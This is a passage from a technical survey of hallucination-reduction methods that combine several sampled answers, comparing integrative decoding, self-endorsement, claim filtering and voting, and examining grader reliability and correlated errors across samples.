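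In one published example, about the computer scientist David Waltz, the greedy answer listed five specific achievements, all of them false according to GPT-4. The merged answer got four out of five claims right. It correctly said that he was a pioneer of natural language processing, that he contributed to machine learning, that he wrote influential papers, and that he was a respected researcher who held posts at prominent institutions. The fifth claim, about what the "Waltz" algorithm is used for, was false. Most of the correct claims would fit many computer scientists, as one would expect if multiplying probabilities favours statements compatible with every sample. A vague truth counts as much as a specific one on the benchmark, so part of the gain on Biographies could come from vagueness, though Cheng doesn't measure whether it does.

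Merging tokens can also blend claims. In an example about the software engineer David Parnas, one sample credits him with the concept of program understanding, and another with recognising the importance of human factors. The merged answer describes foundational work on "software understanding" that focuses on "the human aspects" of development. GPT-4 marked this answer correct, but it appears to join two claims from separate samples.

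GPT-4-Turbo also compared the language of merged and greedy answers on TruthfulQA. It found no difference in 73% to 83% of cases, and neither method had a clear advantage in the rest. These answers are only one or two sentences long, so the test can't show whether a merged text stays coherent over several pages.

### The claim-based methods in the same test

Cheng also ran both versions of self-endorsement, using ten samples and a threshold of 0.8. On Biographies, integrative decoding beat the regenerated answers for all six models, though by at most 2 points for Mistral and Gemma. Selecting a whole sample by its endorsement scores did slightly better than integrative decoding for Mistral (23.3% against 22.6%).

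The large differences are in recall on long texts. The next table shows the change from greedy decoding on LongFact as a range over the six models.

| Method | Precision (points) | Recall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-endorsement, whole sample selected | +0.1 to +2.5 | −2.7 to −0.2 |
| Self-endorsement, answer regenerated | −2.9 to +1.8 | −23.0 to −12.8 |
| Self-reflection | −5.0 to +1.5 | −25.9 to +1.9 |
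| Integrative decoding | +0.6 to +2.2 | +1.9 to +11.4 |

Much of the loss of recall seems to come from the writing step rather than the claim filter. Self-reflection has no claim filter, yet it lost more than 11 points for five of the six models. Selection, which uses endorsement scores but leaves the text unchanged, lost very little. Small models that receive a lot of material may summarize it, even if the user asked for as much detail as possible.

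The comparison isn't entirely even. Integrative decoding used 16 samples on LongFact, while self-reflection used only four because more would not fit in many models' prompts. Wang and colleagues chose a threshold of 1 for their 7-billion-parameter model and 0.8 for the larger one, whereas Cheng used 0.8 throughout. Wang and colleagues' method also limits the writer to about as many facts as an average sample contains, which leaves little room for higher recall. In their own tests, which used shorter biographies, regeneration reduced the number of facts only from 16.8 to 14.9 for the smaller model. Cheng did not test uncertainty-aware decoding itself, whose prompt asks the writer to use all the facts.

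Integrative decoding improved steadily with more samples. Cheng tried 1, 4, 8, 12 and 16 samples on Biographies and found a roughly log-linear relationship, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Four samples were enough for a noticeable gain, and the pattern held at several sampling temperatures. Universal self-consistency and self-reflection did not improve reliably with more samples. With many samples in one prompt, universal self-consistency often chose the first. Integrative decoding avoids this problem because each copy of the prompt contains only one sample. With four samples, integrative decoding took about 11 times as long per token of the final answer as greedy decoding, compared with 71 times for regenerated self-endorsement.

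### Combining models instead of samples

Daheim and colleagues also combine several predictions, but theirs come from different models. They build on minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method from machine translation that selects the candidate most similar to all the others:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y' \in H} \sum_{y \in H} u(y, y')$$

H is the set of sampled texts, and u measures how similar two texts are, for example by the words they share. If u counts shared claims, the sum equals the sum of group sizes in the Lorne table. Sample 1 shares three claims with itself, two each with samples 2 and 3, and one with sample 4, for a total of 8. Selecting a sample by the total support for its claims is therefore a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding.

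Ordinary sampling treats the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as fixed. With limited training data, many other weights would fit the data almost as well. Daheim and colleagues estimate a probability distribution over the weights, draw several models from it, and generate candidates with each. They can compare every candidate with all the others or only with those from the same model. With four models and ten candidates each, comparing across all models takes 1,600 comparisons, while comparing within each model takes 400.

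Daheim and colleagues also have a token-level version that resembles integrative decoding, but it runs several models on the same prompt instead of one model on several prompts. It averages the models' probabilities for the next token, so a single low probability can't rule out a token as it can in Cheng's sum of logarithms. They then sample candidates from the averaged probabilities and still select one whole candidate.

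Using different models can help because an error fixed in one model's weights may recur in every sample from it, while another model may not make that error. Daheim and colleagues found that the benefit of using different models was closely related to how much the models' predictions differed. However, models trained on the same data can still share its falsehoods.

### Flagging doubtful claims instead of removing them

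Filtering can make an answer look more certain than the samples justify. The filtered biography of Lorne doesn't show that the model also generated claims about a medal and a place of death, each in one of the four samples. Readers may conclude that she won no prizes, or that the model has reliable information about her life and the answer is just brief. The two remaining claims also sound equally certain, although only three of the four samples mention Zurich.

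A confidence score computed only from the kept claims can add to this impression. The four claims in the pool have an average support of 0.56, while the two kept claims average 0.88. The higher average describes the text the reader sees, but the lower one is a better guide to how reliable the model is on the subject. A system could report both averages, or list the dropped claims with their scores next to the answer.

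The same scores can also be used to flag claims without changing the text. In the framework of Bouchard and colleagues, a claim that scores below the threshold counts as a possible hallucination, and the system can either mark it or remove it. Marking keeps the true claims that filtering would have lost and shows the reader where to check. That seems better for someone who will verify the answer anyway, such as a journalist or a doctor. But the false claims stay in the text, and the marks may be lost when someone copies it into another document. Filtering is safer if another program uses the answer without human review.

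Hedging puts the doubt into the text, as in "Lorne may have won the Harcourt Medal", so the doubt remains when the text is copied. It also handles contradictions well, because "born in 1901 or 1910" is more honest than either date alone. The model would need the support scores to write such sentences, and none of the three writing prompts includes them. The scores would also have to be calibrated for words like "probably" and "possibly" to match the actual chance that a claim is true.

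Hedged claims are harder to grade as well. If Lorne never won the medal, it isn't obvious whether "may have won" should count as false. Accepting it would reward a model for hedging everything, but rejecting it would treat an honest warning as a hallucination. Factual precision has no category for hedged claims, so it favours methods that delete uncertain claims over methods that hedge them.

A system can also flag a whole answer as uncertain. Daheim and colleagues use the agreement between candidates to decide when a system should decline to answer, for example by passing the question to a human expert. Integrative decoding produces no claim scores, but a system could split the finished answer into claims and check each one against the samples it already has. Cheng did almost exactly this when comparing final answers with their samples, but only to evaluate the method.

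## Measured effects on false claims

Several teams have tested whether answers built from the claims of multiple generations contain fewer false claims than ordinary answers. For biographies, they count false claims with FActScore or a close variant, using a language model to check claims instead of the paid annotators Min and colleagues originally used.

### How the grading works

A claim counts as unsupported if the subject's Wikipedia article doesn't mention it. Suppose the final answer contains three claims about the invented chemist Edda Lorne: that she was born in Graz, studied in Zurich and taught in Basel. If her article supports the first two but doesn't mention Basel, the answer's precision is 67%, whether or not she taught there.

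The studies measure factual accuracy differently, so comparing results within a study is safer than comparing them between studies. Wang and colleagues check claims with a small Llama model that Min and colleagues released, and show it five passages retrieved from the article. Bouchard and colleagues have Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each claim with the article's text. Jiang and colleagues turn off FActScore's length penalty, which lowers the scores of very short answers.

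Scores also depend on how they are averaged. FActScore averages the precision of whole answers, while Bouchard and colleagues report the share of all claims that are correct. If one answer has 10 true claims out of 20 and another has 2 out of 2, the average over answers is 75%, but only 12 of the 22 claims (55%) are true. Averaging over answers therefore favours a filter that cuts answers about obscure people to one or two safe statements.

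### Results of the end-to-end tests

The table shows the main results. "Before" is an ordinary answer from the same model.

| Study and method | Model | Questions | Samples | Measure | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, regenerated answer | Llama 2 7B | 183 biographies | 10 | Precision | 53.2% → 67.7% |
| | Llama 2 70B | 183 biographies | 10 | Precision | 63.1% → 73.1% |
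| | Llama 2 7B | 1,000 from TriviaQA | 10 | Precision | 57.4% → 65.0% |
| | Llama 2 70B | 1,000 from TriviaQA | 10 | Precision | 65.1% → 71.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues, uncertainty-aware decoding | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 180 biographies | 5 | Precision at an equal number of claims | Up to 18% higher |
| Bouchard and colleagues, one answer filtered | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 500 biographies | 10 | Share of kept claims that are true | 72% → about 90% |
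| Thirukovalluru and colleagues, merged answer | ChatGPT | 948 from ASQA | 50 | Reference answers found | 37.1% → 44.1% |
| | ChatGPT | 1,000 from ELI5 | 50 | Reference claims found | 18.7% → 21.4% |
| | ChatGPT | 1,000 from QAMPARI | 50 | Precision | 21.4% → 23.0% |
| | ChatGPT | 1,727 from QUEST | 50 | Precision | 12.1% → 12.5% |

ELI5 is a set of how, why and what questions from Reddit. Its score, like ASQA's, measures how much of the reference content an answer contains. Adding a false claim to an answer doesn't lower either score, so these two rows contain no direct evidence about hallucination.

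Wang and colleagues also report the number of facts per biography. Multiplying it by the precision gives a rough count of true and false facts:

| Method | 7B: true | 7B: false | 70B: true | 70B: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sample | 8.9 | 7.9 | 12.6 | 7.4 |
| Second attempt by the same model | 8.3 | 7.4 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| Chain-of-verification | 5.4 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| Best whole sample, chosen by endorsement | 9.3 | 6.6 | 12.9 | 6.5 |
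| New answer from endorsed facts | 10.1 | 4.8 | 13.4 | 4.9 |

Regeneration removed more than a third of the smaller model's false facts and exactly a third of the larger model's. It also slightly increased the number of true facts, which no filter on a single answer could do. The second row is a control in which the model can correct its answer but gets no endorsed facts. The model barely improves, so the gain from regeneration doesn't come simply from writing the answer twice.

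Chain-of-verification (Dhuliawala et al., 2023) is the usual baseline from outside this family. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them separately and then revises the draft. The method assumes that a model answers simple questions more accurately than it writes a whole biography. With Llama 2 7B, it removed 3.5 false facts per biography but also 3.5 true ones, so precision rose only from 53.2% to 54.8%.

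On TriviaQA, chain-of-verification lowered precision for both models. On the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, it cut the accuracy of Mixtral 8x7B from 68.4% to 56.0%. Wang and colleagues found that some of the checking questions were irrelevant and disrupted the reasoning. The method also relies on the model answering its own questions correctly, which is hard for a small model. In Jiang and colleagues' test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, every version of uncertainty-aware decoding gave a better trade-off between precision and informativeness than chain-of-verification. Both teams ran chain-of-verification themselves, and its inventors might have got better results.

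Self-endorsement helps less when answers are short. On TriviaQA, where answers contained about five facts, regeneration beat selecting a whole sample by only about 2 points, compared with 7 to 10 on biographies. The share of answers containing the correct reply hardly changed (70.0% to 70.7% for the smaller model), so the improvement was mainly in the surrounding details. On GSM8K, self-endorsement reached 80.8%, compared with 80.3% for ordinary voting on the final number.

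### What the 18% and the 2–4% measure

Jiang and colleagues report two gains for uncertainty-aware decoding that are easy to confuse. At the same number of claims as the greedy answer, precision is up to 18% higher. Closeness centrality then adds 2% to 4% over the best competing method. (The paper leaves open whether these are percentage points or relative increases.)

The 18% figure is the better measure of what the whole procedure achieves. It probably depends on pooling, because a filter that only removes claims from the greedy answer would have to keep every claim to match that answer's length. Pooling five answers gives the system many more claims, so it can choose the best-supported ones and still produce a text of the same length.

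The 2–4% gain is mostly a difference between versions of the same procedure that use different scores, since the strongest competitors also filter claims by uncertainty. It measures the benefit of closeness over support, with or without stated confidence to break ties. Bouchard and colleagues found almost no difference between closeness and averaged entailment probabilities, so the gain may not carry over to systems that use those probabilities.

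With a filter strict enough to reach 95% precision, Jiang and colleagues kept 70% more true claims using closeness than using the best baseline. Plain support gives all fully supported claims the same score, so any further cut among them has to be random, whereas closeness can still rank them across different biographies.

All these figures come from one model and one kind of question. Jiang and colleagues also give empty answers a precision of 1, which raises the average. If 10 of 100 answers are empty and the other 90 average 80%, the overall average is 82%. Comparing methods at equal informativeness limits this effect, because empty answers contribute no true claims and the remaining answers must contribute more.

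### A biography with 25 claims

The rise from 0.72 to about 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash is easier to judge in a single answer of average length, which has 25 claims, when the filter drops the lower-scoring half of them.

| | True claims | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| Half dropped at random | 9 | 3.5 | 72% |
| Half dropped by score | 11 | 1 | 90% |
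| Only the false claims dropped | 18 | 0 | 100% |

(The third row is closer to 11.25 and 1.25, since half of 25 is 12.5.)

The filter removes about 1.2 true claims for every false one. That is a good trade-off for a medical leaflet, but perhaps not for a first draft that an editor will check anyway.

At 90% precision, each biography still contains about one false claim on average, which falls far short of the conformal goal that 90% of answers contain no false claims.

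The average also hides differences between people. Bouchard and colleagues seem to have calculated a single cut-off from all the biographies together. If so, the filter may remove only a few claims from a well-known person's biography and nearly all of them from an obscure person's. Some of the gain would then come from writing less about people the model has learned little about. That is sensible, but it doesn't mean that a typical biography of an obscure person would end up with 11 true claims and one false one.

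Precision rose in all ten combinations of model and question set. Filtering by entailment generally helped most, closely followed by the graph scores. Scores based on questions about each claim helped less.

The 0.90 covers only the claims kept from one original answer, so it excludes any errors added when claims are rewritten as new text. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) gives some idea of how large those errors are. Its pipeline split biographies into claims and had Llama 3 8B merge the claims judged true into new text. With perfect splitting and merging, the new biographies would have scored 100%, but they scored 94.4% when the claims came from Mistral 7B and 92.7% when they came from Llama 2.

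The researchers then examined 20 texts with errors and traced the errors in 5 of them to the merging step. If that share is typical, merging lowers precision by one or two points, and the rest of the shortfall has other causes. The sample is small, but it suggests that rewriting would lower the 0.90 slightly without eliminating the gain.

### Filtering and merging have different effects

The headline results combine two operations: removing weak claims and adding claims from other samples. Thirukovalluru and colleagues separate them by testing a filter on one answer alongside their merging method, atomic self-consistency. Both use the same 50 samples to measure agreement. The results for ChatGPT were:

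| Measure | Direct answer | One answer, filtered | Merged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, reference answers found | 37.1% | 36.2% | 44.1% |
| ELI5, reference claims found | 18.7% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| QAMPARI, precision | 21.4% | 24.2% | 23.0% |
| QAMPARI, recall | 13.8% | 12.5% | 20.5% |
| QAMPARI, wrong items per list (estimate) | 4.1 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| QUEST, precision | 12.1% | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| QUEST, recall | 6.8% | 5.7% | 10.4% |
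| QUEST, wrong items per list (estimate) | 4.9 | 2.6 | 7.4 |

The estimates multiply the average length of the lists by the share of wrong items.

Filtering alone gave the highest precision and the fewest wrong items but lost some recall. Merging gave much higher recall and more wrong items, though precision still rose a little because the number of correct items grew faster. With Llama 2 70B, too, filtering had the highest precision on both sets of list questions, and merging did best on ASQA and ELI5.

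Jiang and colleagues' comparison of the greedy answer with the pooled samples suggests the same conclusion. A system that must avoid false claims should either filter a single answer or pool the samples and set a stricter threshold.

Regeneration reduced the number of false facts for Wang and colleagues, while merging with atomic self-consistency increased it, likely because of a difference in output length. Wang and colleagues' method passes on about as many facts as an average sample contains, so well-supported facts from other samples replace weak ones. Atomic self-consistency has no such limit, and its lists grew from 5.2 to 7.1 items on QAMPARI and from 5.6 to 8.4 on QUEST.

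Length alone doesn't explain the gains in recall. Thirukovalluru and colleagues also picked the longest of the 50 samples for each ASQA question. These answers contained 37.8% of the reference answers, hardly more than ordinary answers did. On QAMPARI, the longest lists had a precision of only 17.2%.

Wang and colleagues didn't test a filter on a single answer, so their results separate the effects of removing weak facts and adding good ones less clearly. Selecting the best whole sample achieved about a third of the total gain for both models (5.0 of 14.5 points and 3.4 of 10.0). A selected sample keeps its mistakes, so the other two thirds include both effects.

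### How reliable the graders are

Every precision figure for the biographies depends on a model's judgement. In one of several checks by Bouchard and colleagues, two of them read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 were hard to understand out of context, and the model had missed 3 others. Splitting answers into claims therefore seems to add little error.

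To check Gemini's grading, GPT-4o regraded 400 claims from each of four models. The two graders' agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.78 to 0.84 for claims but only 0.63 to 0.70 for whole sentences. GPT-4o accepted 44% of GPT-4o-mini's claims, compared with Gemini's 50%, but its acceptance rates for the other models were close to Gemini's. The check makes it unlikely that Gemini simply favours its own answers, but it can't rule out mistakes that both graders make.

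Automatic labels do not always match human judgments. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) includes an audit in which annotators judged 300 claims, 200 of them from biographies, without seeing the automatic labels. Where the two annotators agreed, they confirmed 76% of the "supported" labels and 78% of the "unsupported" labels from an automatic grader that used Wikipedia. For a different grader that used evidence from the web, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones.

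These rates would matter a great deal if they applied to the tests above. If p is the precision that the grader reports, the actual precision would be

$$0.76\,p + 0.22\,(1-p) = 0.22 + 0.54\,p$$

A reported rise from 72% to 90% would then be a rise from about 61% to 71%, so nearly half of the gain would disappear. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the formula assumes that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the support score. In fact, among claims with the same grade, those that most samples support are more likely to be true than weakly supported ones. The audit also balanced its sample across combinations of labels, so its rates don't describe an ordinary mix of claims, and Bouchard and colleagues used a different grader. Still, the calculation shows why a gain of 2 to 4 points deserves more caution than one of 15.

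Automatic graders are better at ranking systems than at measuring exact error rates. *Verify with Caution* (2025) compared rankings by seven automatic graders with rankings by human labels on six datasets. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.84 for GPT-4-Turbo and between 0.62 and 0.80 for the others. Ignoring ties, a grader with a correlation of 0.84 puts about 8% of pairs of systems in the wrong order, and one with a correlation of 0.62 about 19%. Graders should still get the order right when the difference is large, as it is between Llama 2's ordinary and regenerated biographies, but they may get it wrong for two similar methods.

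Atomic self-consistency incidentally tests the small grader that Wang and colleagues use. Thirukovalluru and colleagues tried what appears to be the same Llama model as a filter, keeping a list item if the model found support for it in at least one of five Wikipedia passages. On QAMPARI, this produced lists of about 41 items, of which 13% were correct, while filtering by agreement produced lists of 7 items, of which 23% were correct. List questions are harder to check than a birthplace, and accepting support from any of five passages is lenient. Still, the model approved about 35 wrong items per list, so it is not reliable for checking claims in every setting.

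### True facts that Wikipedia leaves out

A true claim can still count as false if the article doesn't mention it. Jiang and colleagues tried to limit this by excluding subjects that had no article or one shorter than 1,500 characters. They still found more true claims labeled false on Natural Questions than on their other two datasets, and they trust the Natural Questions results less.

Omissions in the reference article could make the measured gains overstate or understate the real ones. Suppose Lorne did win the Harcourt Medal, but her article omits it and only one of four samples mentions it. The grader counts the medal as false, so dropping it raises measured precision even though the answer loses a true fact. If all four samples had mentioned the medal, the filter would have kept it and the grader would have counted a true claim as false.

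The first case may well be more common. Most models are trained on Wikipedia and the many sites that copy it, so facts in the article are likely to recur across samples, while true details from a single obscure source are not. To the extent that this happens, agreement between samples predicts both whether a claim is true and whether Wikipedia includes it, and the tests overstate the filter's benefit. Checking the dropped claims against other sources would show how large the overstatement is.

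### Newer models and other subjects

The most recent models in these tests are Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, both from 2025. A brief search found no end-to-end test on a model released in 2026. If newer models make fewer errors, a filter has less to remove. At 95% precision, a biography with 25 claims has about one false claim, and dropping half the text to remove it would lose too many true ones.

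The evidence on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, is also limited. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash reason by default, and filtering improved both models' answers. But Bouchard and colleagues didn't vary the amount of reasoning, and they leave dedicated reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 to future work.

Two methods instead make filtering part of the reasoning. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) estimates the reliability of each reasoning step and uses only the reliable ones in the final answer. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to list its claims with a confidence for each, so that a system can leave out the doubtful ones. Neither method shows whether agreement between full answers works equally well for such models.

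Most of the questions also have answers in Wikipedia. ELI5 is the clearest exception in the results table, and it measures only recall. *SimulRAG* (2025) adapts Jiang and colleagues' merging prompt to scientific questions. The new prompt includes a warning that two claims are not equivalent if a quantity rises in one and falls in the other. *SimulRAG* also uses evidence from scientific simulators, so it doesn't test agreement alone.

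Bouchard and colleagues' results on science and geography questions show how a filter can appear to work well on a new subject without doing much. Using answers by Llama 4 Maverick, they tuned a threshold on one set of questions and applied it to the other. They measured F1, which combines the precision of the kept claims with the share of true claims kept. On science and geography, a support-score threshold tuned on biographies reached an F1 of 0.829, compared with 0.844 for one tuned on the same subjects. They conclude that thresholds transfer with little loss.

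But keeping every claim does just as well on this measure. It retains all the true claims, and the model's accuracy on these subjects was 73.4%, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.734 \times 1}{0.734 + 1} \approx 0.85$$

The tuned threshold was therefore no better than having no filter. F1 penalizes losing a true claim and keeping a false one equally, so with scores this weak, removing almost nothing gives the best F1. Someone who cares more about removing false claims would choose a higher threshold, but the experiment doesn't show whether that threshold would transfer.

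It is harder to define a false claim outside encyclopedic subjects. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts agreed only moderately when judging claims in AI-written news reports (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in a way that mattered. One such claim was that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme expired, when some remained. A claim like this can be nearly right, whereas a stated birthplace is usually right or wrong, and several samples may repeat the same small overstatement.

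## When samples agree on something false

More samples make the support score a better estimate of how often a model makes a claim, but not of whether the claim is true. If a model gives Graz as the birthplace of Edda Lorne, the invented chemist, in 95% of its biographies, the support for Graz approaches 0.95 as samples are added, even if she was born in Linz.

The filter can therefore keep a false claim that the model makes often, or drop a true one that it makes rarely. Extra samples make both mistakes more likely. Suppose a model makes a false claim in 60% of its answers and a true one in 40%, and the filter keeps claims that appear in more than half of the samples. With five samples, the filter has a 68% chance of keeping the false claim and the same chance of dropping the true one. With 25 samples, both chances rise to 85%.

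### False claims that nearly every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured repeated errors within single models using TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. For each wrong greedy answer, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning.

In a comparison of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models grow, and checking whether samples agree can't reveal them.

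The next table shows how well several methods separated each kind of error from correct answers. The ranges are AUROCs over four models and two datasets.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of repeated answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
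| The same probe plus one of a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The first row follows almost directly from the definition, since no correct answer can look more certain than an error that every sample repeats. The other rows are more informative. P(True) still helped in most cases. The probes, small classifiers trained on labelled answers, did better, but they need access to the internals of at least one model.

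The low temperature probably makes repeated errors look more common than they would be at temperature 1, which Jiang and colleagues use. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.85 and the right one otherwise. All 15 samples then repeat the error only 9% of the time. If each answer is a single token, temperature 0.5 raises the probability of the wrong answer to 0.97, and all 15 samples repeat it 63% of the time. However, a filter with a threshold of one half also keeps errors that recur in only 60% of samples, and Tan and colleagues don't count those as self-consistent.

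A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) first selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly with greedy decoding and in five samples. They then put the same questions in two other settings, one where a child asks for help with a school project and one where a student questions a classmate before a test. Some of the answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of those wrong answers had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

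The result held for three measures of certainty, including semantic entropy, and for models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. Models tuned to follow instructions, as chatbots are, were more confident in their errors. In the child setting, about 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9.

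Simhi and colleagues also tested whether a system could avoid these errors by declining to answer when certainty was low. Of the three certainty measures they tried, the one based on the diversity of samples missed the most errors. The Alice and Bob prompt describes Bob as the less able student, so some wrong answers may be role-play. The child prompt doesn't have this problem. The study covers only questions that the model can answer correctly, so it leaves out misconceptions and doesn't show how common confident errors are overall.

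### True details that few samples mention

A claim can have low support because the model doubts it or because the model seldom brings up the subject. If m is the share of answers that address the subject and a is the share of those answers that make the claim, then

$$\text{expected support} = m \times a$$

Suppose a model mentions prizes in a quarter of its biographies of Lorne and names the Harcourt Medal every time it does. The medal's expected support is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. If the model gives a place of death in every biography but names Trieste in only a quarter of them, that claim's expected support is also 0.25. The two claims get the same score even though the model is consistent about the prize and inconsistent about the place of death.

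This problem arises from counting an omission as evidence against a claim, although doing so gave the best ranking on average in Bouchard and colleagues' tests. It probably affects mainly unusual details, which may be the ones a reader most wants. A direct question about prizes would remove the effect of m, because every reply would have to address the subject.

A model may give a correct answer with little certainty. Simhi and colleagues found many such cases, even among questions that the models had answered correctly six times out of six in the original setting.

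### How much correlated votes are worth

Counting votes works best if their errors are independent. Let each of N votes be wrong with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two votes. The variance of their average combines N variances of p(1−p) with N(N−1) covariances of ρp(1−p), all divided by N²:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

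Independent votes would have a variance of p(1−p)/N. The correlated votes are therefore worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At ρ = 0.21, ten votes are worth about 3.5. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of votes is worth more than about 4.8.

For a given question, repeated samples from one model are independent draws. Their errors correlate across a set of questions because the model is more likely to be wrong on some questions than on others. If θ is its chance of error on a question, then

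$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{p(1-p)}$$

The next table compares three imaginary models that are each wrong in 20% of samples overall.

| Where the errors fall | ρ | Most that any number of votes can be worth | Error rate after a vote over many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 20% of samples on every question | 0 | No limit | 0% |
| In every sample on 20% of questions | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| In every sample on 10% of questions, and in one sample in nine on the rest | 0.44 | 2.25 | 10% |

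In the last row, voting halves the error rate even though the effective number of votes is little more than two when a thousand are cast. The effective number describes how much variance remains, so it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) give the same warning in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

### Correlations measured in 2026

Most of the 2026 evidence concerns panels of different models or judges, not repeated samples from one model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) is an exception. The researchers asked 15 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, 529 questions that called for rough numerical estimates. They collected 2.51 million answers and measured each error in powers of ten.

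Hossain and colleagues studied judges that decide which of two responses is better. Their main panel had ten judges, using five small open models with two prompts each, and they also tested recent commercial models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer to each of the 1,000 items.

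| Votes | ρ | Number of votes | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical estimates from one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 30 | 1.1 |
| Numerical estimates from different models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 30 | 1.65 |
| Ten judges from five open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 |
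| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 |

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging 30 estimates from one model reduced the typical error by a median of only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the estimates for each question had scattered around the right answer. Instead, all of a model's samples tended to miss in the same direction. Once they subtracted each question's average error, the remaining errors were practically uncorrelated between samples. The figure of 1.1 votes may not carry over to a biography filter, though, because rough estimates differ from recalled facts and the filter drops claims instead of averaging them.

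Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee independent errors. The three commercial judges were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

Kohli's task is close to that of a classifier or language model deciding whether a sample supports a claim. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The full panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. A third of the items came from those that human annotators disagreed on most, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Still, using several models to judge entailment may add little to using the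 best one alone.

Voting does not reliably improve accuracy on questions of fact. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of polling models on five benchmarks in *Consensus is Not Verification* and found no consistent gain over a single answer, despite using 25 times the compute. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, which appears to describe the same research, extends the conclusion to asking one model many times.

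These negative results are compatible with the useful AUROCs of support scores because a vote has to produce the right answer, while a filter can leave a claim out. If five samples name five different birthplaces, voting can't reliably find the right one, but a filter can drop all five because each has low support. The negative results are therefore stronger evidence against treating agreement as proof that a claim is true than against treating disagreement as a warning.

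### One early error in a long answer

When a model wrongly calls Lorne a painter early in a long answer, it tends to continue with art schools and exhibitions that fit. Suppose 70% of its biographies call her a painter, and 80% of those add that she studied at the Vienna Academy. The academy claim then has an expected support of 0.56 and would usually pass a threshold of one half, although it depends entirely on the earlier error.

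Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model gets a historical figure's profession wrong and writes a whole biography to match. Further samples of the biography are very similar. But when the researchers ask only about the profession in a new conversation, the model gives inconsistent answers, revealing uncertainty that the agreement between biographies had hidden.

Closeness centrality may be especially vulnerable to coherent false stories, because they contain many claims that appear together. If three samples repeat the same invented career, the scores of all its details could rise.

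IUQ, the method Fan and colleagues propose, checks each claim with up to three such questions, each asked three times. On biographies, the average contradiction between the replies and the original text was 7% for GPT-4o and 32% for Mistral Small. On LongFact, whose subjects are better known, it was 3% and 9%.

The doubt that IUQ passes on to later claims fades with distance. If F is 1 minus the average contradiction for a claim, claim i receives the weight

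$$W(c_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{i}\bigl(1-F(c_j)\bigr)\,e^{-\lambda(i-j)}$$

where λ controls how quickly the effect fades and a higher weight means more doubt. If the effect halves with each claim, a claim with 80% contradiction adds 0.8 to its own weight, 0.4 to the next and 0.2 to the one after that. Letting the doubt accumulate without fading reduced the average AUROC on biographies to 0.812, which was worse than passing on no doubt at all. One false claim is therefore a poor reason to reject everything that follows it.

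Short questions helped most of the models, but they helped GPT-4o, the strongest, less. On its biographies, IUQ had an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.732 for support and 0.749 for closeness. GPT-4o contradicted itself least, so there were fewer contradictions for the questions to reveal. The questions also can't reveal an error that the model has learned firmly, because the model will repeat it in the new conversation.

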